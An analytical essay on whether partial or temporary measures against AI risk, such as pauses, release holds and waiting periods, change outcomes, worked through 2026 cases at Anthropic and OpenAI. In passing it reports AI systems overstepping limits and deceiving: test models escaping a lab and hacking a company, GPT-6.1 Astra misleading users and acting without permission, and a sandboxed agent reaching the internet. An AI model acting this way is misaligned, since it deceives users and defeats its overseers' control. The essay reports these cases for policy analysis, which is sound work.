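# Do partial or temporary measures against AI risk make a real difference?

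## What partial and temporary measures are, and why their value is disputed

A partial measure against AI risk is a rule or voluntary step that covers only some developers, countries, activities or risks. A temporary measure ends after a set time or once some condition is met. Many measures are both, such as a company's decision to delay one of its own training runs by six weeks. A worldwide halt with no end date would be neither partial nor temporary. Some people want one, but no government has adopted it.

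AI risks range from criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that humans can no longer take back. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, cited in Fortune (2026), the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI advances causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. If these estimates are even roughly right, removing a small part of the risk could matter a good deal, but people dispute whether actual measures do even that.

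### From training to release

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and companies develop and release them in stages. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting what comes next. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Developers then shape the model with further training, in which people or other models grade its answers and it practises tasks, such as programming, where a computer can check the work. Next, staff test the model and use it internally, increasingly for AI research. Finally, the company releases the model to outsiders, who use it through an app or a programming interface, or download it.

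A measure can act on any of these stages and still leave risks at the others. A ban on new pretraining runs does not stop a company from improving the models it already has. A rule that applies at release does not cover models still inside the company, which can already do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models under test had got out of a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked another company (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one of the two was a pre-release model, so a release rule would not have applied to it.

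Internal use also matters because a company's models can help build better models, which then help build the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. If it takes hold, most of the dangerous progress could happen before customers see any of these models.

### Sorting the measures

Most of the proposals can be sorted by whom they cover, how long they last, and whether they slow the growth of capabilities or add a safeguard.

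A partial measure can cover just one company, as with the decision by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to put off its next pretraining run in November 2026. Other measures cover several companies or countries. A plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in September 2026 would widen coverage in three steps. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes a step that Anthropic takes alone, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then an agreement that includes authoritarian governments, which Amodei admits would be much harder. A rule can also apply only to models above some level of capability or computing power, whoever makes them.

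The simplest temporary measures last for a fixed period. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute open letter that started the present dispute, called for a pause of at least six months. Other measures last until certain conditions are met. A 2025 statement, also hosted by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Such a ban is formally temporary but could last forever if those conditions are never met. The European Union's AI Act has no end date, but it is partial because it covers only some activities and one market.

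Postponing a training run slows the growth of capabilities. Letting outside evaluators into the company adds a safeguard without necessarily slowing anything. Anthropic's own step in the September plan is of this second kind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that evaluators get employee-like access and check whether the company follows the practices it claims to follow. Some proposals do both. A rule that a company must stop training whenever its models fail a safety test is a safeguard until the first failure and a delay after that.

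The distinction matters because we need different evidence to judge each kind of measure. The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time, while the value of an evaluator depends on whether there are problems to find and whether anyone acts on them.

### The six-month pause that did not happen

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its letter in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers, who now number more than 31,000, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted a pause that included every key developer and that outsiders could verify. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and other AI research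 could continue.

Critics asked what anyone could finish in six months. In the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published within days of the letter, staff conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They hoped that a pause would channel political will and ease the competitive pressure on companies that might privately welcome one. They also argued that six months was too short for foreign rivals to catch up. But a pause that short is probably also too short to get much done, unless the main point is to make a start.

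Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for two decades, refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He argued in TIME that building an AI smarter than humans with anything like present methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wrote that the field had taken more than sixty years to reach its current capabilities, that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long, and that there would be no second try after a failure. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a falling ceiling on computing power, tracking of every AI chip sold, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Nearly all of this argument depends on how hard the safety problem is. Someone who thinks it needs two more years of work could accept the same facts and consider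 a six-month pause rather valuable.

The opposite complaint was that a pause would make things worse. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who thought that alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) was going fairly well, gave several reasons later in 2023. Alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real models, so a pause would leave them stuck with old ones. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and developers could use all the saved-up computing power at once when it ended. This "compute overhang" would replace gradual progress with a jump. Research would also move to countries with looser rules. Other critics feared that a temporary halt would become permanent.

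The strength of these objections depends on the length and scope of the pause. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, or grows sixteenfold in a decade. At that rate, it would grow by only about 15% in six months, though chips that companies buy and leave idle would add to the jump in available computing power. The objection about other countries is harder to dismiss. Belrose was criticizing the kind of pause that governments might really impose, a national one with gaps in its coverage. The signers had asked for a pause that covered every key developer, which nobody could guarantee.

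Zvi Mowshowitz replied more favourably in the newsletter post *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, backing the letter but expecting almost nothing from the pause itself. OpenAI could spend the six months gathering data, refining GPT-4 and improving its techniques, then train GPT-5 half a year late with almost half a year of better methods. Mowshowitz thought a pause would make later coordination easier. Companies doubt that their rivals would ever stop, and one successful pause, even a pointless one, would weaken that doubt. The events of 2023 could not settle whether this political prediction was right.

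They could not settle it because no pause followed. The companies kept training, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing models several generations beyond GPT-4. The letter did get some political attention. Within days, the Future of Life Institute reported that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had used it to press governments to move faster on AI ethics. This is the institute's own account of its success, and it does not show that any developer changed what it built.

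### The argument returns in 2026

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing frontier AI development. It had 1,171 signatures at an early count and more than 1,300 later, according to Fortune, and the signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to control the systems, and that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

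The statement asks for the means to slow AI development and leaves open whether anyone should use them. Gold reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow development, while Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote more precisely of tools to slow it "if it ever becomes necessary". The difference matters when measuring the statement's effect. The statement delays no training run, so all its value must come from what governments and companies later build on it.

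The signers were also a minority of employees. Andrew Trask compared the names with LinkedIn headcounts and found that roughly 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Senior people signed at much higher rates than the rest.

Responses to the statement were almost the same as those given in 2023. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for stopping, welcomed the statement as progress but complained that it was still "softpedaling" a danger to everyone alive. The Decoder noted that Danny Sawyer of Google signed it while calling deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. Sawyer's reason for signing was that having a plan is better than responding to a crisis in panic. John Schulman,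 a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the shared awareness that the statement would create.

In September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and adding that progress would still seem fast. Amodei expected that even an extra year or two, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in The Indian Express). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said they agreed, but people who agree about "pacing" can still disagree a lot about what to do. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, Outlook India reports. This would restrict release but leave the models inside the companies unchanged.

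Governments were less supportive. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times newspaper treated the plan as a way to keep China down. Some American legislators wanted much more than pacing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it. Even that bill would be a partial measure in one respect, because it would be the law in only one country.

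### Small, zero and not enough

People who dismiss a measure often fail to distinguish between the claims that it has a small effect, that it has no effect, and that it is not enough.

A measure that lowered the risk from the survey's 10% to 9.9% would reduce it by only a tenth of a percentage point, and hardly anyone would call the remaining risk of disaster acceptable. Neither fact shows that the measure would be a waste of effort. If the disaster were human extinction, that reduction would save about eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

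A critic who says a measure has no effect must show that something cancels it, for example that a rival trains the same model on the same date, while a critic who says it is not enough only has to point to the risk that remains. Yudkowsky made the second criticism of the six-month pause, calling it "an improvement on the margin" but arguing that it would not save anyone. Belrose claimed that the effect is negative, in which case a stronger measure could do more damage.

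There is one situation in which a measure that is "not enough" achieves nothing. If making AI safe takes exactly thirty years of work, anything less doesn't help, and no other delay is coming, then a six-month delay has no effect. But nobody knows how much work is needed. If the amount is equally likely to be anything up to thirty years, a crude model suggests that an extra six months raises the chance of finishing the work in time by about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points, provided that people use the time well and the total time available stays under thirty years.

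A broader reason to expect partial measures to have no effect is that AI might carry a fixed probability of disaster, which no measure could change. Amodei (2026) rejects this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers train, test and hold back their models. That seems right, but it shows only that measures can have an effect, not that any given one does.

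### What a judge of a measure has to find out

Finding the size of an effect takes several steps. The order matters, since a mistake early on carries through to the end.

1. What would happen without the measure? This is the baseline. In 2023 Mowshowitz was unsure whether OpenAI had even begun to train GPT-5, and a pause on a run that nobody has scheduled delays nothing.
2. How much later does a dangerous capability arrive? A six-month pause in training can produce much less than six months of net delay, once one counts the work that continued and the catching up afterwards.
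3. What do rivals do, at home and abroad? If they do the same thing instead, they undo part of the direct effect. That share is the replacement.
4. How much does the extra time lower the risk? The answer depends on who uses it, and on which models they have to work with.
5. If the measure adds a safeguard and causes no delay, does it prevent harm that the developer would otherwise have let through?
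6. What follows politically? A weak rule can be the first step toward a stronger one, or an excuse for not passing one.
7. What does it all cost? Slower progress means later medicines as well as later dangers. Amodei, while arguing for a slower pace, recalls a father who died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure.

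## Working out what would happen without the measure

The counterfactual effect of a measure is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes what would have happened without it, known as the baseline, so it has to be estimated. Suppose a company releases a model in June and says it held the model back from April for safety. If the model would otherwise have come out in April, the safety decision delayed it by two months. If the company wouldn't have had enough chips to serve customers until June anyway, the decision caused no delay, even if the company's explanation was sincere.

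Comparing the world before and after a measure, as people often do, is misleading when the technology moves fast. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 paper from Anthropic, reports that the length of the software tasks AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a measure could remove a good part of the danger and the danger would still be greater a year later.

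### Finding a baseline

The best evidence of what would have happened without a measure is usually a plan that people made before they considered it. OpenAI meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*, so there is a fairly clear baseline for its decision in September to cancel the launch. The baseline is unclear for its decision in August to hold back an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, because Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the timing of that release was already uncertain. The model came out in early September, but outsiders cannot tell whether the hold delayed it by a month, a week or not at all.

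A plan that a company reveals only when it announces the delay is weaker evidence, since the same people supply both dates. The newsletter Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's decision to move its next pretraining run from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the November date. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this hostile newsletter believes there was some delay. The delay is therefore probably real, but we have only Anthropic's word for its exact length.

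Projects can also run late even when the company stated its plans honestly. Suppose a project was going to run three weeks late and the company postpones it by six. The engineers can fix their problems during the postponement, so the measure adds only three weeks of delay. Baselines taken from plans therefore tend to overstate the measure's effect.

The baseline also has to include what everyone else would have done without the measure, and most of the debate over partial measures is about this.

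### The argument that competition cancels everything

Anthropic has itself argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Anthropic then dropped the commitment. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it explains that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise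 It Could Afford* recounts. The headline of PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* overstated the company's argument by calling a pause "basically pointless".

The blunt version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Competition pushes AI development forward, against the measure.
2. Competition settles how AI develops.
3. So the measure changes nothing.

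The first premise is true, but the second doesn't follow from it. One force can be much stronger than another without settling the outcome alone, as when a headwind delays a plane but doesn't stop it.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suspected that people move from the first premise to the second out of a bad habit of treating any force that isn't zero as if it were arbitrarily strong. A delay that can't last forever then counts as no delay, and a regulation that misses some dangerous projects counts as worthless. Grace called this a weak guess and possibly an unfair one, but also gave historical reasons to doubt that economic pressure always prevails. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Scientists almost everywhere have avoided human cloning without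 any explicit agreement between countries. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. These examples show that people can resist or overlook strong incentives, but none of these technologies attracted anything like the money that companies now spend on AI, so we can't infer from them how often people will resist the incentives to develop it.

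Competition completely cancels a measure's effect on risk only if rivals immediately replace everything the measure prevents, and if it makes no difference who builds the system or how. If a rival needs another three weeks, the measure has still caused a three-week delay. And if the rival's model has better or worse safeguards than the one it replaces, the measure has changed the risk, even if a model of the same ability arrived on the same day.

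Sometimes all of this is roughly true. If two companies are about to release nearly identical models at the same time, stopping one of them achieves almost nothing. But someone has to check whether that is the situation in each case.

### How much competition takes back

A graded version of the argument replaces the question of whether competition cancels a measure with the question of how much of it competition cancels:

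**net effect = direct effect × (1 − replacement)**

A measure's direct effect is its effect on those it covers, and replacement is the share of that effect that others undo. If a measure slows the leading developer by 10 weeks and replacement is 80%, the net effect is 10 × (1 − 0.8), or a delay of 2 weeks. The blunt argument corresponds to the case where replacement is 100% and the net effect is zero.

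The 80% could arise if the leader waits 10 weeks and the next developer is 2 weeks behind. The world then gets the new capability 2 weeks later, and the other 8 weeks delay only the leader's own product. In this simple model, one company's pause delays the capability by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. A leader with a 12-week lead who waits 10 weeks delays the capability by the full 10.

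Replacement can exceed 100%. A pause by the leader might bring a rival new customers, money and staff, and the rival might then reach the dangerous capability sooner than it would have in a closer race. At 120% replacement, the 10-week slowdown makes the capability arrive 2 weeks earlier. Anyone who predicts this has to explain where the extra speed comes from, since companies in a close race are presumably already moving about as fast as they can.

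Replacement also depends on how many developers the measure covers. The philosopher Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter individually makes a difference, since the victim would have died anyway, but together they do. Two equally advanced AI companies are in the same position. Stopping only one would not delay a new capability, but stopping both would delay it until a third company reaches it. So the failure of a one-company measure is poor evidence against a measure that covers several.

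Supporters of a measure can make the opposite mistake and credit it with its whole direct effect. Parfit also gives an example of this in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing together on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. A fifth person is ready to take your place on the platform. If each rescuer takes credit for a quarter of the miners, joining the four looks like saving 25 lives, which is more than ten. But the miners survive whether or not you join, and if you do, the ten die. A company makes the same mistake if it counts every week it held a model back as a week of extra safety, without asking what would have happened otherwise.

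### When the outcome turns on a threshold

The formula treats effects as if they varied smoothly, but many are all-or-nothing. A bill passes or fails, and a hospital fixes a software flaw before attackers arrive or after. A small contribution to an outcome like this will probably change nothing, which makes it easy to dismiss.

One of the five mistakes Parfit listed is ignoring small chances. One vote is very unlikely to decide a national election, but if it did it would affect millions of people, and large stakes can make up for a small chance. Shelly Kagan's "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011) works out the arithmetic with a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. The butcher orders a new crate only after selling 25 birds, so 24 out of 25 customers have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise, and the other one triggers an order for 25. If you have no idea which customer you are,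 your expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time.

Mark Budolfson objected in "The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism" (2019) that real supply chains have buffers. Shops throw away unsold meat, and wholesalers hold stock that absorbs small changes in demand. The chance that one purchase triggers anything may therefore be far below one in 25, and the customer may have good reason to think so. The expected effect would then be much less than one chicken.

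A buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If a large enough fall in sales would eventually lead farmers to raise fewer chickens, then some purchases must have a large effect, and the average effect of a purchase stays the same. Someone who can't tell where the threshold lies should still use that average, but the objection holds for someone who knows that the threshold is far away.

Both situations occur with AI. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to fix a serious flaw in any of the next 20 weeks, and attackers will get a capable model somewhere in the middle of that period. Delaying the attackers by 2 weeks has a one-in-ten chance of letting the hospital fix the flaw before they get the model. But if the hospital fixed the flaw last month, or never intends to fix it, the delay is worth nothing. The earlier estimate that six extra months would add one chance in sixty of finishing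 safety research in time also depends on not knowing when the deadline falls. Evidence that the research was nearly complete, or hopelessly far off, would change that estimate.

Thresholds matter less where there are thousands of them. Whether a 2-week delay will protect any one hospital is unpredictable, but across thousands of flaws in thousands of systems, it will let defenders fix a larger share in time, and the overall effect is almost as smooth as the formula assumes.

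### Anthropic withholds Mythos

In 2026 two leading companies held back models on their own, which allows a rough test of all this.

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February. On 7 April it announced one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute called it a step up over earlier frontier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, so that they could find and repair the flaws first. It expanded the group to about 150 on 2 June and released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

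When Anthropic made its announcement, no rival had a public model that came close. Mythos scored 77.8% on a hard programming test, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. The model Meta released the day after the announcement ranked below both Google's and OpenAI's on a general index.

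Then OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Willison (2026) pointed out that it was generally available by 30 April, unlike Mythos, which the British institute had found comparable. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish, though the network had no active defences (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). OpenAI had been preparing a new model since at least March, so none of this required it to react to Anthropic.

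How long Anthropic's restraint kept this level of hacking ability from the general public depends heavily on when Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos.

| Release date without the restraint | Delay to Anthropic's own release | Delay before the public had a comparable model | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February | 101 days | at most 61 days | at least 40% |
| 7 April, the day of the announcement | 63 days | at most 23 days | at least 63% |
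| 9 June anyway | none | none | does not apply |

The first row overstates the delay the measure caused, since companies normally test a new model for some weeks before release. The last row understates it, though it has some basis. R&D World argued that a chip shortage probably also shaped the decision, at a time when Anthropic was already restricting how customers could use their subscriptions. A company that can't serve a large new model to everyone has a commercial reason to offer it to a few big partners first. The middle row seems the most reasonable single guess, and it gives a net delay of about three weeks, far less than the four months in the headlines.

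Rivals' models also did not quite replace Mythos in May. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which did better than the original and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Some rivals were also further behind than others. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was October before Anthropic described a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, as nearly matching Mythos at exploiting flaws. If OpenAI had been that far behind, the same decision by Anthropic would have gained months.

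Anthropic withheld Mythos to let defenders go first, and even a three-week head start let them make repairs that OpenAI's release could not undo. Anthropic reported in its June paper that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in its first weeks. But it found them faster than people could fix them, so the benefit depends on how many fixes reached users before comparable models did, and Anthropic's total doesn't measure that. Tech Trenches also points out that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, though that is much better than everyone having access.

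The restraint had roughly no effect on the speed of AI research because Anthropic kept using the model internally, not because of competition. A measure that restricts customers does not limit recursive self-improvement. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the typical respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

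Amodei described the cost of the restraint in October, in reply to a critic on X. He wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" and that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that such decisions came at substantial cost, but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Amodei gave no sum of money, and he was defending the company's record. Costs and benefits have to be measured against the same baseline. If a chip shortage would have kept Mythos from most customers until June anyway, the restraint did less good than Amodei suggests and also cost Anthropic less.

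### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled long tasks with less help. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking permission, and used outside tools when this was risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

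Customers had plenty of alternatives to the cancelled model. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, recounts that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The cancellation had only a small effect on how capable a model the public could buy that autumn.

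OpenAI's complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra was that it behaved badly, and a rival's model reproduces that behaviour only if it has the same fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6.1 Astra would have overstepped its instructions in three tasks out of a thousand, and that the models people used instead do so in one. The rival models then replace all of the use but cause only a third of the harm. Whether replacements were already on sale is therefore the wrong test here. They were, but the argument that someone else would supply a similar system anyway still fails, because the harm depends a great deal on who builds the system and how.

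The real gap may have been smaller than in this example. The British institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which stayed on the market, was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Nobody has published a comparison showing how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was.

It is also hard to say how much OpenAI lost by cancelling the model. Jain spoke of a trade-off between a model that respects its limits and one that keeps working when a task gets hard. OpenAI lost an October launch, but it hopes to reuse the underlying base model for later GPT-6 models, so it may have kept most of what it paid for. Releasing the model would have had drawbacks too. Florida's attorney general was already suing OpenAI, and a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that same week. Staff might also have left. In August, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom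 argued that even more researchers would have left OpenAI without its pause that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). With these pressures, a company with no special concern for safety might have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra too. The cancellation would have had the same effect either way, but OpenAI's safety rules may deserve only part of the credit.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had suspended training and evaluation of its most powerful models until it had added further precautions. The suspension followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to contact a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Unlike a cancelled release, a suspension like this slows research inside the company while it lasts.

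### Why Anthropic expected little from a pause by one company

Mythos was still unavailable to the public when Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. They argued that a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Verification would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead. They expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

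A pause by one company, by contrast, could happen immediately "but accomplishes much less". It would change who was in front, they wrote, without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Analysts at Fudan University noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its stock market listing three days earlier, and that its own commitment to slow down was vague. A company about to sell shares has an obvious interest in concluding that it need not stop alone, though the argument could still be right.

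"Much less" is a comparison with a coordinated pause, and that comparison is hard to dispute. When several developers have similar capabilities, replacement is high if one of them stops and much lower if they all do. The Mythos case supports this, since OpenAI matched the model's hacking ability within weeks of the announcement. The case probably understates the problem, because Anthropic withheld a finished model but kept training and using others. It would have lost more ground to competitors if it had stopped training.

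Still, a pause by the leader does more than change who is in front. It also delays the most advanced capabilities, because the others first have to catch up. In his October reply, Amodei put Anthropic's lead at several months. If that was accurate, a pause by Anthropic alone could have delayed the next advance by up to several months, as long as the pause the 2023 open letter called for across the whole industry. A lead that long is hard to reconcile with the claim that stopping alone would achieve very little. If the lead was really a few weeks, as the hacking tests suggest, the June paper was closer to the truth and Amodei overstated what Anthropic had sacrificed.

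By November Anthropic was prepared to delay a training run without waiting for anyone else to do the same. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he went ahead with the six-week delay.

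## Turning a measure into days or months of delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could improve security and alignment first. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company may not use it to develop more capable models, though staff may still use it for alignment, security and safety work. The same day, Amodei proposed a law that would impose the same kind of waiting period on all frontier developers, initially for 60 to 90 days, and let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

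Anthropic is also withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improve. As with Mythos, this restricts customers but does little to slow research inside the company.

### Two ways to judge six weeks

Amodei called six weeks "substantial". He reasoned, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. More progress also happens in six weeks than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about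 twice as fast as a year earlier.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called Amodei's promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". After the September plan, Häggström had pictured a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when it ought to stop. He thought he should have written 85 instead of 50 once he saw the numbers.

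Investors didn't seem worried about the cost of the six weeks, though the evidence is weak. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

Amodei and Häggström were measuring different things. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay could erase half of that lead, a real sacrifice for a company. But the effect on risk depends on how much the sacrifice delays dangerous capabilities overall, which can be very little even when a company gives up much of its lead.

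Outsiders cannot check when the six weeks begin or end. They never saw the November date, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that they will not see pretraining start either. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for pretraining to begin. The newsletter criticizes the 14-day wait on similar grounds, because Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities research and safety research. Amodei wrote that an evaluator could judge that line, but he did not promise that anyone would check the 14 days or publish a record of how staff used the new model.

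Anyone estimating the delay has to take Anthropic's dates on trust until someone examines both the training schedule and the use of new models. The embedded evaluators from the September plan could do this, and Amodei notes that Anthropic has begun working with them.

### From six weeks to three days

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, used a computer model of AI research to estimate the net delay from each of the three measures. In the model, computing power, human researchers and AI systems together produce better algorithms and more capable AI, which then speeds up the research. The forecasters ran the model with and without each measure and compared the dates on which AI reached a given milestone. Nobody knows the right settings for such a model, so they repeated the comparison with many combinations of settings and reported the median delay.

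*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median overall delay of 2 to 3 days from a six-week delay in pretraining, a reduction of about 95%.

Two other members of the project, Larsen and Dean (2026), help to explain why. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they argue that a measure can slow AI development only by reducing an input, such as computing power or labour, or by making a company use its inputs less efficiently. Postponing a training run hardly does either. Anthropic keeps its researchers, chips and existing models, and it can use the chips for experiments in the meantime. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, final training runs take up only about 10% of the computing power that goes into research and development. By January the researchers will also know more than they did in November, so the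 delayed model should be better than one trained on time. Mowshowitz made the same prediction about GPT-5 in 2023.

Anthropic does lose some progress, because it gets a better base model six weeks late. If the new model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days delays research by about two and a half days, which is where Lifland's estimate falls. If it would have made research 50% faster, the delay is 14 days. So the estimate depends heavily on how much one new pretraining run adds to what the company can do with its existing models.

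Amodei concedes part of this in a footnote. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports, in Russian, his statement that Anthropic's smaller-scale work continues and will make up some of the six weeks, but far from all. Both he and Lifland could be right, because the next Claude model could easily come out five weeks late while the arrival of AI that automates research, which the risk depends on, is delayed by only three days.

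Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. One reason to suspect this is that pretraining happens in large separate runs, whereas a simple model treats progress as smooth. Some abilities may require a new base model rather than further training on the old one. If AI that automates research needs the very model that Anthropic postponed, much more of the six-week delay would carry over to the arrival of that AI. Even so, a delay of a few days looks like a better guess than six weeks.

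### Why a two-week wait adds up

Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would slow AI progress more than the six-week delay, provided that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The median delay would then be about 2 weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research, and about 4 weeks for a later milestone, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. For the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days, the medians are about 2 months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second.

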